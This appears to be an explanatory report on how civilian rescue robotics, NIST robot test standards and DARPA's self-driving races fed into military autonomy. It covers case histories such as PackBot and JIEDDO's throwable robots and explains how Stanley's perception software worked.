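# How civilian and disaster-response robotics programs have seeded military autonomy

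## What counts as a transfer from civilian to military robotics

Since the late 1990s, universities, companies, hobbyists and public agencies have built robots for non-combat tasks such as searching collapsed buildings, driving vehicles, finding lost hikers from the air and mapping storm damage. Armed forces later adopted some of the results, including software, parts, data, test methods and the products of companies that contest teams had founded. In several cases they had also paid for the original work, mostly through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funds high-risk research.

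The claim that these programs "seeded" military autonomy is a causal one, and such claims are easy to get wrong in robotics. A rescue robot and an army robot may look alike because the army copied the rescue design, because one laboratory designed both, or because there are a limited number of ways for a tracked robot to climb stairs.

### Autonomy, link by link

Autonomy is a machine's ability to sense, decide and act on a task without step-by-step human control. It comes in degrees. Teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot directly by remote control, is at the opposite end of the range from full autonomy, and some machines switch between the two during a single job. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted, then adopts one much like this.

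*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reduces autonomy to three capabilities: sensing, deciding and acting. For the study, SIPRI researchers catalogued 381 military systems with autonomous functions in twelve countries. For a robot that has to navigate, it helps to divide these capabilities further into sensing, locating, mapping, planning and control. Sensors collect raw data. Very often one of them is a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The robot must then work out where it is, build a map, plan a path across it, and drive its motors so that it stays on the path, even on gravel or a wet ramp. Engineers call the layered software that does all this an autonomy stack.

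Locating and mapping depend on each other, and this is where much of the difficulty lies. Take a robot at position (x, y), facing in direction φ, whose lidar picks up a wall at distance r and at angle θ from straight ahead. The wall belongs on the map at the point

(x + r cos(φ + θ), y + r sin(φ + θ)).

The lidar supplies only r and θ. The rest comes from the robot's estimate of its own position and heading. A heading error of one degree misplaces a wall 50 meters away by almost 90 centimeters, roughly the width of a doorway. GPS supplies the position outdoors but doesn't work in a tunnel or under rubble, so there the software has to infer the robot's position from the map it is still drawing. Doing both at once is called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM.

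A military buyer can adopt one part of a civilian robotics project without the rest. An army may want a contest team's mapping software but have no use for its robot, which is one reason outsiders find such borrowing hard to spot.

The whole chain is harder to build for some tasks and surroundings than for others. According to SIPRI, air and open water are comparatively easy because they hold few obstacles and obey well-understood physics. Land is harder, and a city center is much harder than a factory floor or a motorway, since no programmer can model every combination of events in advance. SIPRI's list of what makes an environment difficult includes poor visibility to sensors, lack of structure, clutter, movement, and an adversary trying to defeat the machine. A collapsed building can have all of these except the adversary. Soldiers therefore have good reason to be interested in rescue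 robots, although the designers of those robots have had no reason to prepare for an enemy.

Autonomy in movement is different from autonomy in choosing targets. SIPRI's researchers think it is imprecise, "if not meaningless", to call a whole system autonomous, and ask instead which functions the machine performs by itself. Their example of the simplest possible control system is the landmine, which follows a single rule, to detonate if the weight on it falls within a set range. A landmine cannot navigate, but no human decides whom it kills when it detonates. A robot that maps a flooded mine shaft has a far more sophisticated control system but does not select targets.

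US policy also draws the line at target selection. Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from a human operator (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says this test concerns the operator's role and has little to do with technical sophistication. It adds that international forums have no agreed definition. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary published by Just Security in July 2026, points out that it is unclear what the Pentagon means by a target group.

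Most of what armed forces have taken from rescue and racing programs concerns movement. They had little need of rescue roboticists for autonomous targeting. SIPRI dates that technology to the 1970s, though its performance still fell off quickly in clutter and bad weather when the institute surveyed it in 2017. The division between movement and targeting is not strict, however. In a paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets as well as the drone that strikes. On their view, a program that only interprets images could become part of a weapon system. That possibility is more relevant to disaster-mapping software than to a robot's ability to climb stairs.

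### Who paid, who entered, and for what task

A robotics program can be civilian in its funding, its entrants or its task, and a program called civilian may meet only one of these criteria. DARPA paid for the self-driving races, and universities, companies and amateurs entered them. DARPA also paid for the disaster-response robot contest, which had the civilian task of entering a wrecked industrial site and doing what a human rescuer would do. The rescue-drone contests and the work on standard tests for rescue robots were largely civilian in both funding and task.

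What "seeded" can mean depends on who paid for the work. *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin 2016) explains that DARPA does no research itself but designs, funds and oversees projects carried out by universities and companies. A university team in a DARPA race is therefore much like the researchers the agency ordinarily funds. The military demand came before the civilian effort, and without the race DARPA could have signed contracts with many of the same laboratories. In such a case, saying that civilian work seeded the military result is close to saying that military research produced military technology through a public event. Arkin and Sukhatme even see the transfer running in the opposite direction, with the races as military technology that brought major advances to civilian self-driving cars.

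When DARPA funded a rescue task, rescue may have been the aim, a convenient stand-in for another aim, or both. The claim that civilian robotics seeded military autonomy is most meaningful when civilians funded the work, because no armed force had ordered it. Those transfers also leave the fewest records, so the best-documented cases tend to be the least clearly civilian. A defense contract lists a sponsor, a sum and a purpose, whereas anyone can download free software without leaving a name.

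### Dual use, and what moves

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. The term was in use by 1982, when the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* called a growing share of technology dual-use and gave industrial robotics as an example. The panel behind the report was weighing fears that American know-how was leaking to the Soviet Union. Companies were by then funding research on such technology for purely nonmilitary ends, so the government could no longer count on secrecy rules and contract terms to contain it. Two recent papers date the term's origin too late. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*,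 could trace it no further back than 1993. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* traces the original meaning to the years after the Second World War, when it referred to nuclear materials that could be used for weapons or energy.

Governments have used the concept of dual use for two different purposes, according to Reppy's *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*. One is export control, which keeps advanced technology from hostile states. The other is purchasing policy meant to get a country's own military to use more civilian technology. In export law, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, and explicitly includes software.

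The descriptive sense of dual use is enough for tracing what moved from one field to another. An army robot that clears mines is a military use whether or not anybody objects to it. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens separate this sense from a regulatory and a normative one, and argue that people go wrong when they draw a moral judgment from the description. Righetti and Boulanin prefer a broad sense that contrasts a good intended use with a possible harmful one, because they worry about militias and terrorists as well as armies.

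Boulanin classifies technology as civilian or military by its end use, and the two are often indistinguishable in basic and applied research. They diverge at the development stage, when the eventual user's requirements come in. University rules can reinforce this split. MIT lets its researchers take military money only for basic and applied research, and Boulanin counts such restrictions among the reasons academics found companies alongside their university work. A search for transferred devices alone would miss the people and firms that carried the knowledge.

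Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, adds further kinds of transfer. He wrote the paper for a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and first responders, and reviewed literature from several fields, selectively by his own description. He argues that algorithms, data sets, expertise, standards, ways of buying, organizational routines and concepts move between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings. A flood-mapping system may later support border surveillance. The term "vulnerability assessment" can be applied to both flood victims and an enemy target, with quite different meanings. Routines move less visibly. When a screen puts certain alerts first, the organization eventually comes to see that order as how the job is done, and builds it into its training and procedures. Transfers also run from military to civilian use, as when armed drones and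 the habits that go with them enter domestic policing.

Most of these are possible trajectories, and Longo presents them as such. An investigator can use them to decide where to look, but they don't establish that any particular system followed one. Longo also notes that promoters of civilian drones have sometimes stressed search and rescue to calm public worries about military associations, so a rescue label is weak evidence of a rescue purpose. He adds that when a project serves both soldiers and firefighters from the start, no transfer is needed. He asks developers, among other questions, whether the same data fusion is meant to locate both "victims" and "enemy forces".

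In the strict sense, a transfer is the documented movement of people, software, parts, data, tests or companies from a civilian program into a military one. Categories and routines can move with them, but these count only if someone can identify the manual, training course or interface that carried them.

### Four questions for each case

A civilian program counts as the source of a military one only if there is a documented link between them, not just a resemblance. Good evidence would be a contract, a shared code base, a named supplier, or a purchasing document that cites a civilian test. Righetti and Boulanin give two examples. ROS, an open software toolkit for robots that its developers intended for civilian work, has a military counterpart called ROS-M. Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones with Betaflight, an open-source flight program. Such evidence is limited because autonomy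 is mainly software and, as SIPRI observes, is hard to track. Patents can also show links, and *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (2022) uses them to study artificial intelligence, but a patent search will miss free code and people who change employers.

The more an army had to rebuild a civilian technology, the smaller the share of the final capability that came from the civilian program. A theoretical paper takes far more effort to reuse than a mature software package, and Righetti and Boulanin caution that even experts may struggle with somebody else's code if it lacks proper testing and documentation. Military users also tend to care more about performance, survival and reliability, while civilian users tend to care more about cost and ease of use. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on military innovation, has argued that people underrate the obstacles to adapting civilian technology for military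 use.

A transfer may get as far as a study, a trial, a purchase, or use in operations, and these stages are far apart. The lag is the time between the civilian demonstration and one of these milestones, so a figure for it is meaningless unless the milestone is given. Armies do not always take the steps in order. American soldiers used small robots extensively in Iraq and Afghanistan, but in 2015 Arkin and Sukhatme wrote that the machines had still not become standard equipment, partly because the services bought them by methods designed for tanks and planes.

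The hardest of the four questions is the counterfactual one of whether armed forces would have obtained the capability anyway. A civilian program's contribution is the number of years earlier they obtained it because of the program. The actual date is on record, but the date without the program has to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as a rival military project or an older system that already did much the same job. Even a perfectly documented transfer may have made a difference of only a few months.

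Whether a transfer has occurred can depend on the definition used. Suppose a fire service pays for a contest in 2012 in which robots search a flooded parking garage, and the winning team publishes its SLAM software. An army laboratory evaluates the code in 2014 and tries it in tunnels in 2016. In 2019 the army buys thirty robots from a company founded by two members of the team, but no unit has yet used one on an operation.

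The link is well documented, since both the code and the founders appear in the purchase documents. The company made considerable changes to the robot. It replaced the bright lamps, which would give away the robot's position, with infrared ones, encrypted the radio, and rewrote the routine that made the robot stop and wait whenever it lost contact with its operator. The lag is two years to a study, four to a trial and seven to a purchase, and there is no figure for the lag to use. The robot chooses its own path through a tunnel, but a soldier interprets the pictures, so the army acquired autonomy only in movement.

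For the counterfactual, suppose the army had its own mapping project, due to finish in 2020. In that case, the contest saved the army about a year. But if the army's engineers had been reading the winning team's papers, the 2020 date is a poor estimate of when they would have finished without the contest, and the true gain may have been larger. If the defense ministry had paid the fire service's bill, the link, the changes and the lag would be the same, but there would be little reason to call the seed civilian.

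### Timeline of the programs

| Years | Program |
|---|---|
| 2001 onward | RoboCup Rescue Robot League |
| 2004 and 2005 | DARPA Grand Challenge |
| 2005 onward | Standard test methods for response robots, US National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| 2007 | DARPA Urban Challenge |
| 2007–2014 | UAV Challenge Outback Rescue |
| 2009 onward | ArduPilot |
| 2012–2015 | DARPA Robotics Challenge |
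| 2018–2021 | DARPA Subterranean Challenge |
| 2019 | xView2 Challenge |

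## Rescue robots and the tests used to buy military robots

### From Oklahoma City to DARPA

John Blitch, a US Army Special Forces officer, took part in the rescue effort after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Bomb squads already had robots, but the machines were too big and heavy for rubble. Blitch was working on a master's degree and changed his thesis topic to disaster robots, according to *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), which he later directed. The roboticist Robin Murphy co-advised the thesis. In 1996 Blitch published one paper on artificial intelligence for urban search and rescue and another, with Murphy, on how armed forces might deploy unmanned ground vehicles.

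DARPA launched its Tactical Mobile Robotics program in 1997, with ten contractors and $50 million to spend over five years. Blitch took charge a year later. Behar (2002), in *The New Mobile Infantry*, credits the program with 43 prototypes and 18 distinct robots, most small enough for one or two people to carry in backpacks. Blitch had both military and civilian uses in mind. The program's logo showed a city and a pile of rubble, and Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, gives its intended uses as hostage rescue and military search and rescue, with an obvious second use in civilian rescue. Blitch asked his contractors for robots that could get up after a fall, recover from a loss of radio contact, keep track of their own position, resist tampering and get around complex obstacles. All but tamper resistance would be as useful in a collapsed building as in a war. The program was still only partly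 civilian, because the Defense Department paid for it and soldiers were the first customers.

The program's best-known product was PackBot, a small tracked robot made by iRobot, a company spun off from MIT. iRobot had built the prototype, Urbie, with two universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to NASA, Urbie was originally meant for military reconnaissance in cities, but its light weight and toughness also suited it to police and rescue work. Urbie could climb several flights of stairs without a driver, using onboard sensors and vision software to find the steps and stay centered on them.

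### The World Trade Center, September 2001

Blitch filled out his retirement papers at the Pentagon on September 10, 2001. The next day he loaded some of the program's robots into his pickup, put his uniform back on and set off for New York. On the way he called colleagues and asked them to bring their robots. The first robots entered the rubble shortly after midnight on September 12. This was the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue.

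Murphy led one of the four teams, which also kept the records. Between September 11 and 21, while there was still some hope of finding survivors, rescuers called the robots out eight times and used them four times, in eight voids. An average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest lasted just under 25 minutes. The total was somewhat more than the 54 minutes that eight average runs would take, because the teams searched at least one void twice. During one twelve-hour shift they spent 13 minutes searching and most of the rest waiting. Few parts of the pile were safe to work on, and many rescue teams either had not heard of small robots or assumed they were the large ones that bomb squads use.

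Only three models went into the pile during those days. Two were shoebox-sized crawlers made by Inuktun to inspect ducts and pipes, with a cable running back to the operator. The third was Foster-Miller's Solem, a 15-kilogram bomb-disposal robot. The robots reached 5 to 20 meters into the rubble, compared with about 2 meters for a camera on a pole, and could enter spaces too narrow or too hot for people and dogs. They found several sets of human remains but no survivors. Behar credits 17 robots with finding seven bodies, though some of the models brought to New York never went onto the pile.

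One crawler lost a track, probably because heat had softened the rubber, and a piece of metal jammed another. Office paper filled many of the voids, and on average something blocked the camera for 18% of a run. The cables snagged so easily that a handler had to tug on them about once a minute. But the only robot lost was the wireless one, the Solem. Its radio link failed seven minutes into a run, and its safety rope broke when the crew tried to pull it out. Rescuers at the site also missed two of the three sets of remains in one video, even though they watched it repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape.

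Human operators drove all the robots by remote control because, according to Murphy, the surroundings were unexpectedly complex, the sensors were too limited, and rescue workers did not trust a machine to search by itself. The Inuktun crawlers and the Solem also had no interface through which a computer could steer them. The laser rangefinders of the day were too large for the crawlers, and a single flat scan would not have shown whether a robot had room overhead. PackBot had an onboard computer but no software for autonomous control. iRobot's earlier machine had software for righting itself, for mapping, and for what Murphy calls "victim (or intruder) detection", which picked out skin color, heat and motion. Longo asks developers about this same overlap. Engineers could not readily move any of the earlier machine's software to PackBot.

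PackBot did very little in New York. The federal rescue teams turned it down because it was clearly an early prototype. Its operators tried it for a few hours in damaged buildings nearby, where mud on the stairs stopped it partway up. In *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*, David Platt, the Army sergeant who led the military team during the later recovery phase, mentions only practice runs in an abandoned parking garage.

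### What the Army took to Afghanistan

The Army recalled Blitch to active duty in January 2002 and ordered him to assemble a team of robots. The military first deployed PackBot that July in Afghanistan, where soldiers who had never trained with it sent it into caves, bunkers and buildings and across live minefields. NASA attributes the decision to General Jack Keane, then the Army's vice chief of staff, who had seen pictures of soldiers clearing caves with grappling hooks and wondered why they weren't using the robots the military had invested in so heavily. A version with an arm for bomb disposal went to Iraq. By September 2004, DARPA was listing PackBot among its success stories in both wars (DARPA, 2004). Other manufacturers supplied robots for Afghanistan too. Defense Industry Daily estimated that one $11.9 million contract from September 2011, mostly for the Afghan government, covered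 several hundred bomb-disposal robots.

There is little evidence that the rescue work in New York changed the robot the Army used in Afghanistan ten months later. PackBot had barely taken part in the rescue work. The model that went to war could right itself with a pair of rotating flippers, but its forerunner could already right itself before 2001. After New York, Murphy instead recommended a robot that could run either way up, because a cramped void may leave no room to turn over.

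The clearest redesign came after Foster-Miller lost its first Solem and built a replacement from spare parts, with wider tracks, better lights, a camera that could pan as well as tilt, and cable control. It worked at the site for the next two weeks. Platt does not connect these changes with any model the Army bought later, and soldiers had already used the Solem in Bosnia to help move explosives.

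*MPRS (URBOT) Commercialization* (Ciccimaro, Baker and colleagues) describes another Army project, to build hardened small robots for the 10th Mountain Division so that engineers could check tunnels and sewers for trip wires. PackBot, the Solem and this machine were all available or in development, so the Army would very probably have had small robots in Afghanistan without the rescue effort in New York. That effort may have helped by showing that such machines could be useful outside a laboratory, and Behar reports that it reinvigorated researchers working on robots for soldiers. Rescuers did not get priority for the robots, and by 2004 military orders were contributing to long delivery times for the models they had used.

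The robots soldiers received also had little autonomy. Pacis, Everett and colleagues state in *Enhancing Functionality and Autonomy in Man-Portable Robots* that every robot the US military had deployed in a war zone by 2004 was strictly teleoperated. Blitch's program had produced more advanced software, and DARPA handed the program to a Navy laboratory in San Diego at the end of fiscal 2002. Engineers there installed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's obstacle-avoidance code on a research robot that already carried a mock Gatling gun for experiments in aiming by remote control. They planned to move the best algorithms to field robots, including PackBot, only after this testing.

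Meanwhile, military robots went back to disaster work, including at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which PackBots and Foster-Miller's larger Talons entered in 2011. According to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Inspires Better Emergency-Response Robots*, robots developed with DARPA money eventually helped to assess damage and clean up, but they were of limited use during the worst of the emergency, which led DARPA to hold its contest for disaster-response robots. CRASAR counted 24 disasters between 2001 and 2016 in which responders used ground robots, and most of the robots were models that had been in New York. On this record, more hardware moved from the military to rescue than from rescue to the military.

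### How NIST tests a robot

Civilian rescue work had a better-documented influence on military purchasing through its tests. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security began paying the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, to develop standard tests for emergency robots. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* names Homeland Security as the main sponsor. Substantial support came from the Justice Department, DARPA, the Army Research Laboratory and JIEDDO, the Pentagon organization for defeating improvised bombs. So the money was mostly civilian, but NIST's robotics work had older military ties. Its manufacturing engineering laboratory had earlier listed Blitch's DARPA program among its sources of funds.

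The engineers began by collecting more than 100 requirements for 13 categories of robot from federal search-and-rescue teams. To turn a requirement into a test, NIST specifies an apparatus, a procedure for the operator and the test administrator, and a metric, but not how the robot should be built. The apparatus is abstract and cheap, often just lumber and plastic pipe, so that a laboratory in Germany can build the same one and compare its results with those from Maryland.

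NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* describes a test for climbing stairs. The stairs slope at up to 45 degrees and have wooden or steel treads, which may be wet or dry. The side walls are at least 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 meters apart, depending on where the buyer expects to use the robot. An expert chosen by the manufacturer drives the robot, so the score is about the best a buyer can hope for. The expert works from a station where they can't see or hear the robot directly. The robot passes if it has no failures in 10 repetitions, no more than one in 20, or no more than three in 30.

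The aim is to be about 80% confident that the robot will succeed at least 80% of the time. The arithmetic bears this out if repetitions are independent. A robot whose true success rate is exactly 80% has this chance of succeeding ten times in a row:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

A borderline robot that fails during the first ten repetitions can still pass after 20 or 30, which adds about 2.9 and 5.9 percentage points, respectively, to its chance of passing. Its total chance is about 19.5%, so the rule rejects it about four times in five and rejects worse robots more often.

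NIST's guide includes a made-up score sheet for 30 repetitions on a 45-degree staircase. The robot loses a track on the 7th, flips over on the 13th and drops its camera on the 28th. Its 27 successes are just enough to pass. The trial takes 15 minutes, so the score is 27 ÷ 15 = 1.8 successful repetitions a minute.

A buyer would set a target and a minimum for each test that matters, then compare that score with those of rival robots. The guide's example of a lightweight reconnaissance robot has five essentials: weight, sharpness of vision, radio range, the ability to inspect the underside of vehicles, and the ability to climb wet steel stairs at 45 degrees. A buyer may well accept a slower climber that is easier to carry. When the robots arrive, the manufacturer's expert repeats the tests. The guide suggests accepting a robot that reaches at least 80% of the original score, which in this case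 would be 1.44 repetitions a minute.

### What the competitions added

NIST refined many of these tests at RoboCup Rescue, an annual competition that NIST engineer Adam Jacoff founded with a Japanese colleague in 2000–2001. Teams send robots into a mock-up of a partly collapsed building to find victims and map the interior. The arena consists largely of draft versions of the tests, so organizers can watch many different designs attempt the same apparatus and see whether it separates good robots from bad ones. Early competitions produced around 100 trials. By 2021, Jacoff told Federal News Network, there could be 400 in three or four days, and the data informed purchasing decisions. *Using competitions to advance the development of standard test methods* (2012) reports that teams also built the apparatus in their own laboratories and used it for other work. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* calls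 competitions a main driver of the whole process.

Quince was the only robot to reach the upper floors of a damaged reactor building at Fukushima. Its designer, Satoshi Tadokoro, told NIST that the robot would not exist without the institute's test methods.

A robot that scores well on the tests may still fail in real rubble. Murphy found the voids at the World Trade Center far more demanding than the course NIST had built for the early competitions. NIST claims only that a robot that fails the relevant tests will probably fail in the field, and that one that passes has a much better chance of succeeding.

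The competitions also encouraged more autonomy than users adopted. For years contest robots had scanned their surroundings with lasers, drawn maps and searched automatically for hazard labels. After a series of exercises in 2015, Jacoff, Virts and Saidi noted that emergency responders had still not deployed this capability. The standard tests require a remote operator, and they reward autonomy only insofar as it improves the robot's performance or reduces the operator's workload.

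### Throwing robots over a wall

JIEDDO made the best-documented military use of the tests. Responding to an urgent request from the field for reconnaissance robots light enough to throw, it chose 27 of NIST's tests to specify what it would buy. NIST's chart of the selection is dated June 2011, six years after Homeland Security started funding the work.

The rescue-based tests did not cover throwing, so NIST added the Throw Distance test. Someone throws the robot over a 2.4-meter wall after a run-up of no more than two steps. The operator then checks that it still works by driving it around a circle 4 meters across, reading hazard labels through its camera and, if it has a microphone, listening to numbers played inside a barrel. The cycle repeats at least ten times. Manufacturers were reluctant to throw their own products at first. Some then changed their wheels, sprockets or materials, and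 one gave its robot a way to hold its orientation in flight. In this case the test did change military products, although the requirement behind it was also military. The rescue project contributed the method of testing and an organization that already knew how to apply it.

According to NIST's guide, JIEDDO initially bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan. Trade publications disagree about the numbers. Mobility Engineering's *Pentagon Explores Use of Small, Throwable Robots* reports three models and about 50 of each, while Shephard's *US prepares micro-UGVs for Afghanistan evaluation* reports four models, about 100 of each, and a proposed later purchase of about 5,000. Defense Daily reports that JIEDDO paid $5.3 million for more than 100 Dragon Runner robots and spare parts, or at most $53,000 per robot. Four orders of that size would total about $21 million,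 so the $32 million may include later deliveries.

JIEDDO would almost certainly have bought throwable robots without NIST, since the request was urgent and several companies had models to sell. The military also had other ways to test them. In 2002 the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio was already driving tactical robots around a track until they broke or ran out of power, and then through mud, culverts and loose pipes. It later became one of the first outside laboratories to install NIST's tests. NIST's work therefore probably helped JIEDDO choose better among the available robots and led to sturdier ones. NIST believes that the first versions would "almost certainly" have failed at some point in soldiers' hands. That is plausible given the redesigns, but NIST was judging its own process, and the unimproved robots were never sent to Afghanistan for comparison.

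The broadest measure of the tests' influence is NIST's figure of more than $60 million in robot purchases. Jacoff and his two colleagues gave this figure on a page about the 2015 exercises, where they said the robots were bought for soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams. NIST repeats it on its *Ground Robot Tests* page, created in November 2016 and updated in October 2024, but describes the buyers as military and civilian organizations dealing with improvised bombs. The figure therefore seems to date from 2015 or 2016, and NIST has not published a higher one since.

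NIST also has not separated out the military share of the $60 million. If the total includes JIEDDO's $32 million, as seems likely, the military accounts for at least that much, or roughly half. The rest may include other military orders as well as purchases by civilian agencies such as the New York fire department and the Washington-area bomb squads. According to the Service to America Medals in 2021, the US military, Homeland Security and other agencies spend tens of millions of dollars a year on robots for hazardous work and rely heavily on NIST's standards when they buy. That figure covers all their spending on such robots, so it cannot simply be added to the $60 million. By then, NATO bomb-disposal teams had also adopted some of the tests.

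## Self-driving competitions and military ground vehicles

### The one-third goal

The throwable robots were small, and soldiers drove them by remote control. Congress had set a more ambitious goal in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025). Remotely driven vehicles would have counted, but each would still have occupied a soldier full-time and might have stopped when it lost its radio link. A useful unmanned fleet of that size would therefore have needed a good deal of autonomy.

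The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found that robots could not reliably detect obstacles off-road, especially "negative" ones such as ditches. Nobody had evaluated their off-road perception on unknown terrain, at night or in bad weather, and they had essentially no ability to follow unstructured roads. The report found no evidence that a robot could cross country in combat at militarily useful speeds, and recommended that the Army put perception first. It warned that without progress each vehicle might need four or more people to run and maintain it, and noted that the Army's users were skeptical and had not decided what they wanted the vehicles for.

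### Three races

In 2003 DARPA announced a race across the Mojave Desert for vehicles with no human control and offered the winner $1 million. *DARPA Grand Challenge* (Fulton and Pransky, 2004) connects the race to the one-third goal and presents it as the first time in 45 years that the agency had looked beyond its usual contractors to the public. The longer-term aim, according to DARPA (2014), was to develop vehicles that could replace people in hazardous operations such as supply convoys. The purpose and the prize money were therefore both military, although Stanford's 2005 team had civilian backing from Volkswagen, Intel, a venture capital firm and Red Bull.

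| Date | Course | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2004 | 142 miles of desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada | 15 starters from 107 registered teams | None finished; the best went about 7.4 miles |
| October 8, 2005 | 132 miles of desert, starting and ending at Primm | 23 starters from 195 registered teams | Five finished; Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours 54 minutes |
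| November 3, 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base at Victorville, California | 11 finalists | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in about 4 hours 10 minutes |

The vehicle that went farthest in DARPA's 2004 race got stuck on a rock. The next day, DARPA announced a second race and doubled the prize. In that race, held in 2005, two Carnegie Mellon vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, finished behind Stanley in 7 hours 5 minutes and 7 hours 14 minutes. An entry from the Gray Insurance Company of Louisiana came fourth in 7 hours 30 minutes. TerraMax, a military truck entered by its manufacturer, Oshkosh, took 12 hours 51 minutes, exceeding the ten-hour limit.

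Much of DARPA's 2005 course followed dirt roads. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 GPS points with a speed limit and a corridor width for each stretch. The corridor was 3 to 30 meters wide and mostly matched the width of the road. When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one, so the software did not have to handle moving vehicles. DARPA had also told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the whole course, so Stanford's engineers concluded that the race was a software problem.

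### How Stanley drove

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser rangefinders on its roof, each tilted down at a slightly different angle. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe in *Stanley* how the car turned the laser readings into a map. The software divided the ground ahead into a grid. It marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby readings in it differed in height by more than a critical amount, such as 15 centimeters. If a cell had readings but no two differed by that much, it was marked drivable. Cells with no readings stayed unknown.

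This simple rule fails on a bouncing car. A half-degree error in the car's estimated tilt shifts the apparent height of the ground 22 meters ahead by about 19 centimeters, enough to make a flat road appear to contain an obstacle. In the team's test data, the rule marked 12.6% of known drivable ground as blocked. A positioning system accurate enough to prevent this would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

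The engineers noticed that the error depended mainly on how much time had passed between two readings, because the tilt estimate drifts. So they treated the difference in height between two readings, z₁ and z₂, as uncertain, with a variance that grew in proportion to the time between them. The software marked an obstacle only if

P(|z₁ − z₂| > h) > α,

where h is the critical height and α is a confidence threshold. Suppose two readings differ by 20 centimeters and h is 15. If the lasers took them almost together and the typical error is 2 centimeters, the chance of a real step higher than h is about 99%. If enough time has passed for the typical error to reach 10 centimeters, the chance falls to about 69%.

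To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labeled the strip under the wheels as drivable and strips to either side as obstacles, then adjusted the thresholds to fit those labels. The share of drivable ground that it wrongly marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of the side strips that it marked as obstacles barely changed.

The lasers could find obstacles out to about 22 meters, which was far enough for 25 miles per hour. The team thought it would need 35 to finish in time, so it used a color camera to look farther ahead. The color of a desert road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so the software had to learn it while driving. It took a patch of ground that the lasers had just found drivable, usually 10 to 20 meters ahead, located the same patch in the camera image, and used its pixels as examples of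 drivable ground. It then searched the rest of the image for similar colors, and could often identify road out to 70 meters.

The software stored what it learned as a small set of color clusters, each with an average color μ, a spread Σ and a count of the pixels behind it. It compared a new cluster with each one in memory by the distance

d = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

which is the squared difference in color, scaled by how variable the two clusters are. If the closest match was near enough, the software merged the two, weighting them by their pixel counts. A stored cluster with 300 pixels and a new one with 100 would thus give an average a quarter of the way toward the new color. If nothing in memory was near enough, the software added the new cluster and, when memory was full, discarded the one with the fewest pixels. The counts also decayed over time. Merging coped with a slow change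 in the light, and adding clusters coped with a sudden change of surface. In a qualifying run, the car adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second.

Color is a weak guide to whether a car can cross something, and Stanley used its camera only to adjust speed, not to steer. If the camera detected no drivable corridor out to 40 meters, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour, at which the lasers alone were sufficient. Thrun's team estimated that without the camera Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later, in about 7 hours 5 minutes. That was roughly Sandstorm's time, so the camera may have won Stanley the race.

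Stanley always drove at the lowest of three recommended speeds. The first was based on the planned path, including DARPA's speed limits and the sharpness of the turns. The second came from a program that checked for faults such as a lost GPS signal, and the third depended on how rough and steep the ground was. Over the relevant range, the jolt from a bump rose in proportion to speed. If a rut at 25 miles per hour produced a jolt 25% above the permitted limit, the software would slow the car to 20, where a similar rut would just reach the limit, and then gradually speed it up again. The car slowed only after hitting the first rut, but this still helped because ruts tend to come in groups. The engineers set both the jolt limit and the rate of speeding up from recordings of a human driver.

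One of Stanley's most useful behaviors was staying near the middle of the road, since rocks, brush and fence posts are mostly at the sides. GPS supplied the route but was not enough by itself. At Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road near the finish, Stanley drove on average 66 centimeters to the right of the center of DARPA's corridor, and its engineers suspected that following the corridor's center line would have been fatal in many places. When GPS failed, the car could keep track of its position for up to two minutes, at no more than 10 miles per hour. It couldn't drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

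### What the 2007 race added

In the Urban Challenge, eleven robots drove through a mock town alongside about three dozen conventional cars. They obeyed California's traffic rules, waited their turn at intersections and chose their own routes. DARPA scored them on driving behavior as well as time.

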